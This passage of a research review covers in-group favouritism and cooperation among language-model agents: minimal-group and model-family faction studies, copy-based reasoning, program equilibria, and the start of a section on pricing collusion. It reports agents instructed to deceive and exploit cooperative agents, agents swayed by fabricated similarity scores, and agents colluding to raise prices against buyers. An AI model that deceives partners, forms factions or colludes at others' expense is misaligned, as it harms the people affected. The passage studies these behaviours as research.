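Favouritism can also arise without either motive. Montrey and Shultz simulated 1,000 players split into two arbitrary groups, with each player linked to ten random neighbours. Cooperating cost 1 point and gave the partner 3. For each neighbour, a player estimated how often that neighbour cooperated when the player cooperated (*p*) and when the player defected (*q*). The player cooperated if *p* exceeded *q* by more than one third, because cooperating then had the higher expected payoff (3*p* − 1 > 3*q*). Players who tracked every neighbour separately soon cooperated about 84% of the time, with insiders and outsiders alike.

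The researchers then stopped players from telling outsiders apart, so each player kept only one pair of estimates for the whole other group. Cooperation with outsiders rose quickly at first, because players learned about the whole group from every encounter. Cooperation between groups then collapsed, while cooperation within groups lasted. When one outsider defected, the player lowered its estimate for the whole group and began defecting against outsiders who had done nothing wrong. Those outsiders then retaliated against the player's whole group.

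These players had no attachment to their group and no initial belief that its members were kinder. Their only limitation was that they could not tell individual members of other groups apart. Favouritism fell when the benefit of cooperation was raised. It also fell when the population was divided into more groups, because fewer neighbours then shared the blame for one defection. With only two groups, cutting the number of neighbours to three did not reduce it. An AI agent that records its partners' makers but not their individual names would have much the same problem.

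### The first tests on language models

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a minimal group experiment with 64 agents based on GPT-4o mini, each playing a school student. Each agent chose one of 13 columns, which set how many points two other students received. Column 7 was neutral, and lower columns favoured the first student. In one version, column 7 gave each student 12 points, and column 4 gave the first 15 and the second 9. The table shows the average column chosen when only the first student belonged to the agent's group and, for comparison, when both did.

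| Outsider's approximate loss per point the insider gains | Other group are agents | Other group are humans | Both students in agent's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.78 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.84 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.78 |

The agents clearly favoured their group over other agents, even when this reduced the two students' total. The bias disappeared when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only if the model believes humans are present. When they wrote into the agents' profiles that any "human" was really simulated, a small bias returned, averaging 6.38 in the version with equal gains and losses. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that agents treat humans as an out-group by default. However, it tested only one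 older model, and "human" is not an arbitrary label like Group A.

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, studied how favouritism develops over time. Twenty agents interacted for 500 turns, each choosing how to treat a random partner, for example by cooperating, complimenting or criticising. These actions changed trust scores between 0 and 1, which the agents saw in later turns. Agents trusted both groups equally when group labels were hidden, but when the labels were visible, all six open models developed more trust within groups than between them, by 0.014 to 0.100 on average.

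Lee also tried to create scarcity by limiting the most valuable friendly actions to two in every ten turns. Favouritism was weaker under this limit in every model, although theories of group conflict predict that scarcity strengthens it. The limit itself may have caused this, since agents had expressed their favouritism partly through the restricted actions.

None of these agents had to give up anything of their own to favour a fellow group member. Wang and colleagues told each agent that it would receive no points from its decision, but also that its final outcome would depend on how others divided points, which may have suggested a reason to support the group. In Lee's simulation, an agent lost no trust by acting in a friendly way.

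Some models also decline to take part. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychology experiments on language models, reports that GPT-OSS-120B refused up to 24% of requests to divide points between groups. In the same version of the task, it refused about 2% of the time when the researchers gave it a personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable. An average that leaves out refusals could therefore make a model look more willing to favour a group than it is.

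Group membership can affect which answers agents accept as well as how much they give. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one if it came from a peer with a similar persona. Removing the persona descriptions eliminated most of the difference. However, agents that agree with a peer are not necessarily giving up some of their own payoff to cooperate.

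### Label and history when giving has a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when agents must give something up to favour their own group, using 15 OpenAI models and 3 Claude models. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of each group, and a log recorded the gifts it had made and received. The agents then made a series of separate decisions, each time dividing ten points between one candidate from each group.

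Favouritism is the in-group candidate's points minus the other candidate's, so a score of 10 means the in-group candidate got everything. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when an agent with no history sees the group labels. The history effect is how much further it rises when the agent also sees the log of the ten rounds. The agent had to give away all ten points in the free version of the task, but could keep as many as it liked in the costly version.

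| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

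Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a clear label effect in the free version. When these agents could keep points, their median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. The history effect usually rose, reaching about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also extended to strangers who joined after the tenth round, whom the agents knew only by their labels. In the free version, history could often add little because the label alone already brought the in-group candidate nearly all the points.

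The version in which giving is free also seems to encourage agents to act out their group membership. Its prompt told the agent that it would receive nothing either way. Deleting that sentence reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, even though giving was still free.

Making agents give from their own points clearly weakened the label's influence, but the raw scores exaggerate how much. Agents with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, which left fewer to divide unequally. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and had a label effect of 2.6, which is 43% of the six points it gave away, compared with 62% in the free version. The raw scores also overstate how much a history increased bias. Most models kept fewer than three points when they had a history, so the history effect reflects greater generosity as well as greater bias.

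### Histories that removed or reversed favouritism

Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones to find out which parts of the history mattered. In the first script, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split their points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The fourth was the same as the first, except that the in-group candidate had been stingy to the agent and the out-group candidate had been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly version, with labels hidden but the candidates' names visible.

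| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 0.5 | −5.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

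Favouritism nearly disappeared on every model when the log showed even splits, and reversed when it showed the agent's own group favouring outsiders. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the conduct they have observed. A fixed loyalty to their own group would not reverse like this, and greater generosity can't explain the reversal because it would not change which group an agent preferred.

When the group's habits conflicted with how a candidate had treated the agent, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models judged the candidate by that treatment, and the four smallest judged by the group. Showing the labels made some mid-sized models favour their own group more. GPT-4o, for example, went from favouring the generous outsider by 1.3 points to favouring the stingy insider by 1.4. Because the agents were responding to how they themselves had been treated, this is direct reciprocity. It doesn't show that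 they would respond equally to a reputation earned with others.

GPT-6 Astra and the two larger Claude models split their points evenly in live societies, whether or not they lost anything by giving. But Astra and Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group when a scripted history showed groups doing so, so they were not simply impartial. In the live societies, they had started with even splits and never saw anything else. Opus 5.5 copied scripted generosity toward the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism toward its own.

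Even a weak label effect can matter when agents interact over repeated rounds, because they have no past behaviour to copy in the first round. If they favour their own label in that round, they create the history they later conform to. The effect of history reached full strength after only two rounds in GPT-5.6 Terra, while GPT-4.1 was still becoming more partial after ten.

Chen also tested why favouritism persisted when the group labels were hidden. It fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models when the two candidates were given new names. The agents had remembered which names belonged to their group, so hiding the labels does little if the names stay the same. But new names also prevent an agent from rewarding a generous outsider, because it can no longer link anyone to their record.

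Chen ran only four to eight societies per condition, although each involved many decisions. When the prompt described the same task in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect was consistently large across four wordings only in the nine stronger OpenAI models, so Chen makes the full claim only for those. Chen ran a smaller set of tests on the three Claude models and tested no other developer's models.

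### Factions among model families

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic label, an agent's model family. They had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open families, such as Gemma and Qwen, play two games. In the election game, the group had to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In the exclusion game, the agents voted to remove one another until only a few remained. Each agent could message two others in every round.

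The researchers told some groups every agent's true family and told other groups nothing. In a third condition, they shuffled the family labels so that every agent had a false label and was given false labels for its peers. They then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and measured how closely these clusters matched the labels. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.

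| Labels shown | Election game | Exclusion game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

Agents without labels formed no factions, so similar writing or reasoning alone does not make models of one family group together. When the labels were false, the factions followed them much more closely than the true families. The models were unlikely to notice that the labels were false, since without a label they named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers. Colour labels such as teal and coral also produced factions, so the reputation of particular companies can't be the main cause.

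The factions made it harder to reach a decision, as these success rates show:

| Game | Agents | No labels | True families | Shuffled families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% |

Average success across these five settings fell from 96% without labels to 81% with true ones. Labelled groups also took about 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text. The average leaves out the exclusion game with 25 agents, in which only 8 of 100 groups succeeded without labels and none did with them. In another test, groups elected a leader to answer difficult science questions. Showing the true families lowered the share of correct answers from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve.

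This result is compatible with Chen's finding that labels have little effect, because an agent lost nothing by voting for a member of its own family. Labels also had large effects in the version of Chen's study where agents had nothing to lose. Del Giudice and colleagues deliberately removed any personal gain or loss so that only the label could explain the factions. Their games are coordination problems rather than social dilemmas, since a group failed because its members couldn't agree, not because anyone profited by defecting.

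The exclusion game ended when the number of survivors was no larger than the smallest family, so the members of one family could all survive by removing everyone else. The prompt offered no reward for surviving, but a model might still have preferred to stay in the game, which could be one reason why factions were stronger there than in the election.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the model family from the agents while leaving it visible to the operator. This is compatible with the earlier proposal to give AI agents identifiers if partners see an agent's name and record but not its maker. Chen's results and Montrey and Shultz's simulation both suggest keeping individual names, because agents need them to tell cooperators from defectors.

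### Rivalry between teams

Group membership can also raise cooperation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory about people, that repeated interaction and competition between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament: one without teams, one in which two teams of three played only against each other, and one in which agents played both the other team and their own teammates. The table shows the share of moves that were cooperative.

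| Model | No teams | Only against the other team | Against everyone, with teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 fit the theory, and most of their extra cooperation was between teammates. Cogito cooperated most when it met only opponents from the other team, and it treated teammates and rivals about the same. It also did worst on questions about the game, so it may have understood the situation less well.

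The prompts suggest a simpler explanation than rivalry. Agents without teams were told to aim for the highest personal score, while agents in the combined tournament were told to aim for the highest team score as well. Two teammates earned 6 points together if both cooperated, 5 if one did and 2 if neither did. Cooperating with a teammate therefore always raised the team's score, so telling agents to aim for the highest team score largely removed the dilemma between teammates. A fairer test would keep the goal the same and change only whether the teams compete.

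Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they knew the opponent's team. Cooperation rose from 27% to 39% for Qwen3 and from 29% to 43% for Phi-4, but with only five tournaments per condition, the margins of error overlap. The stated goal could explain this increase too, since two of each agent's five possible opponents were teammates.

### How agents compare with people

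Chen ran further experiments on whether the agents behaved like people when a group betrayed them, disgraced itself or became poor. Together with the studies above, these experiments allow a fairly detailed comparison of agents and people.

| Pattern found or expected in people | Language-model agents | Same? |
|---|---|---|
| People favour an arbitrary group | Most models do, but much less when giving has a cost | Partly |
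| Betrayal weakens attachment to the group | Stated attachment turned negative on all 15 OpenAI models | Yes |
| Minorities show stronger group effects | On GPT-4.1 mini, history added 5.8 points in a minority and 4.3 in a majority | Yes |
| People judge a disgraced insider more harshly than an outsider | Several models gave a cheating insider 1 to 4 points more than a cheating outsider | No |
| People leave a poor group for a richer one if they can | On 14 of 15 models, agents took at most 10% of free offers to move | No |
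| Scarcity increases favouritism | Favouritism was weaker in Lee's six models | No |
| Rivalry increases cooperation within a group | Two of three models cooperated more with teammates, but their goal also changed | Unclear |

In the betrayal experiment, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. On most models, agents then kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points and stopped giving even to members who had not taken part. When a neutral third group was available, on 14 of the 15 models at least 92% of agents gave up 3 points to leave their group.

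How the group responded to the betrayal strongly affected how much GPT-5.6 Terra favoured it later. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, the model favoured its group by 2.3 points if the group had not responded, 6.1 if the culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the other members had publicly reprimanded them. The culprits still received almost nothing. Chen argues that the reprimand had the largest effect because it shows what conduct the group accepts, whereas an apology comes only from the individuals at fault.

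Conformity also fits how the agents treated a member who cheated. They gave that member nothing, and nearly all gave up a point to disavow it, but they treated uninvolved members as before, since one member's offence doesn't change how the group usually behaves. Chen also predicted from the theory that agents would become more generous to the whole group after a member shared a prize with it, but on nearly all models they did not. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated conduct. This explanation is reasonable, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

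Direct reciprocity is a competing explanation for part of the history effect. Where each group favours itself, an agent receives more from its own group than from the other, so repaying gifts would look like conformity. A betrayed agent likewise learns from a reprimand that most members are on its side. But repayment can't be the whole explanation, because 13 of the 15 models still favoured their group by at least 4.5 points when the log contained only the agent's own past gifts and so showed none to repay. These models may simply have continued the pattern in the prompt.

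Conformity to observed conduct therefore explains much of what language models do once they have a history, but not why they favour their own group without one. Tajfel's participants had seen nothing of their new groups' behaviour, and neither had the agents that still favoured partners who shared only a group label, by about 2 points, when giving reduced their own payoff. People may bring expectations about groups from the rest of their lives, and models may have absorbed similar expectations from human writing. The human experiments suggest testing what those expectations are by telling an agent that its partner belongs to the same group but doesn't know that they share it. If the agent then stops favouring the partner, it was expecting something in return.

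## Playing against a copy, another AI or a human

An agent that meets a copy of itself may have a reason to cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice. This reason doesn't depend on group loyalty, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is a good one.

### The argument for cooperating with a copy

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that he ran by letter with twenty friends. Each friend sent in a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter thought they should cooperate, for these reasons:

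1. All the players face the same situation, and they know it.
2. All of them decide by reasoning alone.
3. A valid argument convinces every rational person, so they must all reach the same answer.
4. Either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
5. Each player earns more if everyone cooperates, so a rational player cooperates.

Hofstadter calls this way of thinking superrationality, but most of his friends didn't share it. Of the first seven replies he reports, five were defections, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. Sidney Nagel, who defected, reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed.

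The third step failed for this group, since the friends did not all reach the same answer. The step is safer for copies of a computer program, because a program that uses no randomness always gives the same output for the same input. It is less clear for language-model agents, because two copies of a model may receive different prompts and their output is partly random. In CoopEval, where the harness draws each player's action separately, two copies that both answer "50%" would choose alike only half the time.

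Lewis (1979) had already made Nagel's objection in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, by comparing the dilemma with Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a person can take $1,000 that is in plain view, and also gets $1 million, but only if a predictor foresaw that they would leave the thousand. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets the million only if the other player leaves their own thousand. The other player's choice takes the place of the prediction, and if that player is a copy, the prediction would be very accurate. Lewis thought a player should take the thousand however alike the two are, because it makes the player $1,000 richer whatever the other does, and nothing the player does now can change the other's choice.

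Lewis's view is a form of causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action indicates, so it recommends cooperating with a close enough copy. Two copies that followed it would each get a million, while two that followed Lewis would each get a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that the million is either already there or not, so the players never had a choice about it.

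### How alike the partner must be

Suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's, and expects the partner to make the same choice with probability *m*. With the standard payoffs, it expects 2*m* points if it cooperates and *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m* if it defects. Cooperating is better if *m* is greater than 3/4.

Lewis gives a general threshold of (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the gain from defecting divided by the gain from the partner's cooperation. Here *r* is 1/2. In his example it is 1/1,000, so the partner need only be slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

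The probability in Lewis's formula is the average of the chance of a match if the agent cooperates and the chance of a match if it defects. This matters when the partner simply cooperates most of the time. Two agents that each cooperate 95% of the time, whatever the other does, will choose alike in about 90% of games. But each should expect a match 95% of the time if it cooperates and only 5% of the time if it defects, so the average is 50%. It would earn 2.9 points on average by defecting and 1.9 by cooperating. A record of agreement is therefore not enough to justify cooperating, because the partner's likely choice has to vary with the agent's own.

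### Programs that read each other's code

Designers can make copies cooperate without settling this dispute. Suppose each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, no player could gain by submitting a different program.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Each then gets 2 points. A player who submits a different program instead gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects. Lewis's objection doesn't apply here, because the choice of program affects what the partner does.

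Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". One extra space in the code would cause mutual defection. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust program. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates how the partner's program plays against it and copies that move. Two such programs simulate each other in nested simulations until one cooperates outright and the others copy it.

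If the partner's program cooperates with probability *p* against this one, the partner expects 1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* points. This rises with *p* at a rate of 1 − 2ε, so cooperating is the best response if ε is below one half. At ε = 0.05, a partner that always defects earns 1.1 points and one that always cooperates earns 2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation-based programs respond identically to any two partners that behave alike, even if their code differs.

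### Language models as programmers

Until recently, research on such games was almost entirely theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand a strategy from its code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also scrambled all the other names. Models made more mistakes with programs that used randomness.

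Next, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code while it ran. The agents then saw the code and the scores and wrote new programs, for ten generations in all. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

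These agents mostly did not rely on reading their opponent's code, which their programs inspected most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves. The game lasted ten rounds, so the agents could use ordinary direct reciprocity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether language models would find a program equilibrium in a game played once.

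The researchers also simulated what would happen if the better-scoring types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

### Cooperation based on measured similarity

Agents with different owners will rarely show each other all their code, and a neural network can't easily take in another network as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single number measuring how much two players' policies differ can be enough for cooperation. Each player submits a policy that cooperates if its measured difference from the partner's policy is at most some threshold. In the paper's example, the measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0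 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If one then lowers its threshold to 0.8 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.2, so this player cooperates 60% of the time and its partner 80%. With the standard payoffs, the player expects 1 + 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 2 points, the same as before. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 points and defecting on a cooperator 4, the player would get 2.8 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, but with the standard payoffs the player loses nothing by deviating this way. As with programs, the equilibrium depends on a causal link, because a player who changes its policy changes the number its partner sees.

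Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, this method can support every outcome that full access to code can. They also proved that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, if the measure meets some natural conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This would avoid the disputes over terms described earlier.

Learning such policies is harder. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex one-shot dilemma, and without preparation the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. In 26 of these runs the pair partially cooperated, and across all 28 the pairs achieved an average of about 56% of the possible gain from cooperation.

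### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models to maximise their own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Some prompts also gave a percentage for how similarly the partner reasons and reaches conclusions. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

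Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and its responses often gave the causal reason that it had no control over its partner's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but defected again at higher levels. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

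Some models switched below the 3/4 threshold, probably because they interpreted the percentage differently. Their written reasoning often assumed that the partner would copy their choice with probability *b* and otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is 1/2. This is consistent with Lewis's formula. Under this assumption, the partner always matches defection and matches cooperation with probability *b*, so the average of the two matching probabilities is above 3/4 whenever *b* is above 1/2.

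The models also responded sensibly to the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points for each player whose partner cooperated, the threshold under this reading fell to 20%, and with 7 extra points it fell to 11%. Three of the five models tested then cooperated almost fully once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%, depending on the model. In their reasoning, the models nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the group's welfare, so they seem to have cooperated for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. If that trend continues, more models may cooperate with partners they believe to be similar.

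But models did not reliably ignore meaningless similarity scores. When the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, though not always when the score was 100%. A dishonest operator could exploit this by inventing a high score.

Finally, the researchers calculated real similarity scores for five models and had them play each other. The models achieved 73% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on agreement about moral dilemmas, but only 2% when they were based on answers to very hard exam questions. When models instead rated each other's similarity from answers and explanations, they achieved between 55% and 73%. Kundu and colleagues rank the moral-dilemma score just above mediators, but they appear to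 compare their prisoner's dilemma result with CoopEval's average over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediators and contracts all did better, at 77% to 84%.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested a simpler signal, the partner's name. In their public goods game, two models each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds and chose how many to contribute. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6 and was split equally, so each contributed point returned 0.8 to the contributor. Each model was told that it was playing with either "another AI agent" or its own model, for example GPT-4o with "GPT-4o".

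In the two-player experiments, the second description was false because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Long and Teplica instructed each model to prioritise either the common good or its own payoff, or gave it no goal. They ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of goals under each description.

A repeat of the experiment used reworded prompts. The table shows how many more points per round, on average, a model contributed when told it faced itself. Both players had the same goal.

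| Model | Common good, original prompt | Selfish, original prompt | Common good, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, using the models' own names lowered contributions when both models had been told to seek the common good and raised them when both had been told to be selfish. When neither had a goal, the names raised contributions by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. The effects were much smaller with the reworded prompts, and some reversed.

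The repeat experiment changed the wording, dropped the reminders of the rules and the opponent's name that the original gave every round, and no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution. Any of these changes could have weakened the effect. In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the repetition, once noting the "SEVENTH reminder" that it was playing against itself.

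The last experiment used real copies. Four instances of one model played together, all with the same goal, in 50 games for each goal and description. These were the effects of telling them that they faced themselves:

| Model | Common good | No goal | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 2.5 points more | More in the first half | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 1.5 points more | No clear difference | Less, with earlier defection |
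| Qwen3 235B | More in the first five rounds | No clear difference | Up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

With the common-good goal, the true label raised contributions in three of the four models, whereas the false label had originally lowered them. The models had no direct way to check the label, so its truth can't easily explain the difference. The number of players and the prompts had also changed. In the reworded prompts, a model played "against" another AI and had an "opponent", but played "with" its own model in a game where "everyone" starts at zero. This friendlier language could have raised contributions by itself.

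The copy argument explains these results poorly. If it were right, a model would contribute more when it believed it was playing itself, especially if it was selfish or had no goal. Only the selfish pairs in the original experiment clearly fit this pattern. The models also seldom mentioned in their reasoning that they were playing themselves. A model's name may instead work as a group label, like the family names that split teams into factions. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln that distinguishes between these two explanations. Its agents cooperated when they expected their partner to reason as they did, and whether they shared a model mattered less.

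### When people play with machines

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Drivers, for example, are less likely to give way to a self-driving car than to a human driver. One explanation is that people distrust algorithms. Another is that they feel free to exploit a partner they think is less sensitive to social cues and sanctions.

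*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the penalty depends on how an agent behaves. In each round, the 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a new partner and then played a prisoner's dilemma. They knew whether each partner was a person or a machine. The machines were language-model agents, each with one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help the participant, selfish agents pursued only their own interest, and fair agents balanced their own interest with the common one, slightly favouring their own.

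| Agent | Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners | Agent's promises to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | No significant difference | Occasionally broken |
| Cooperative | 0.52 standard deviations lower | Always kept |
| Selfish | 0.97 standard deviations lower | Often broken |

Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people but cooperated with them less. Unconditional cooperation is known to encourage this kind of exploitation.

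Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. The personas differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that breaking promises helps. Fair agents, for instance, also reached agreements with participants more often than the other agents did. Researchers would need to vary promise-breaking alone to test whether it affects cooperation.

Telling people that a group member was an AI rather than a human made no detectable difference to how much they cooperated in one experiment. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three, each with a bot as the fourth player, for ten rounds of a public goods game. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Players could contribute up to 100 tokens a round and saw only the group's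 total afterwards. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5. People given either label were also about equally likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards. About a fifth of participants doubted what they had been told about their group, but excluding them did not change the main result.

How much the bot contributed made no significant difference either. Some bots contributed everything and others nothing, which changed each player's earnings by 37.5 tokens a round. If people did not visibly respond to the fourth player's contributions, they had little reason to respond to whether it was a human or a bot. Mutzner and colleagues attribute the result partly to the anonymous feedback, which hid each member's contribution, and partly to the human majority in every group. They contrast it with a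 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, who found a machine penalty when people believed all their partners were machines. In that study, letting players punish one another did not remove the penalty, but letting them both punish and reward one another did.

An AI label might therefore matter more in groups whose members can see who contributed what. Mutzner and colleagues suggest testing this by making the AI's contributions visible. Repeating their experiment with each member's contributions visible would also show whether people judge the AI by its contributions or by its label.

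## When cooperation among agents harms others

Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others. Pricing is the best-studied case. Competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, and customers are better off when the sellers defect.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simulated market that many later experiments have copied. Two sellers offer similar products that cost each of them 1 to supply. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of buyers who choose the first seller is

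e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

where the 1 in the denominator represents buying nothing. In the one-shot game, the equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential buyers and only these two prices to choose from, the profits are:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
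|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

The sellers cooperate by charging the high price. Each seller earns more with the low price whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. This cooperation reduces the buyers' surplus, which is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay, from 71.5 to 32.7. The buyers' loss of 38.8 exceeds the sellers' gain of 22.9 because 21 of the 94 customers stop buying.

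As in other repeated games, retaliation can support cooperation. If a rival charges 1.92, a seller free to choose any price would earn the most that period by charging about 1.66, for a one-time gain of about 7. If the rival then charged the competitive price forever, the seller would lose about 11 in every later period. This threat is enough to deter undercutting if the seller values next period's profit at least 40% as much as this period's.

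### Simple learners

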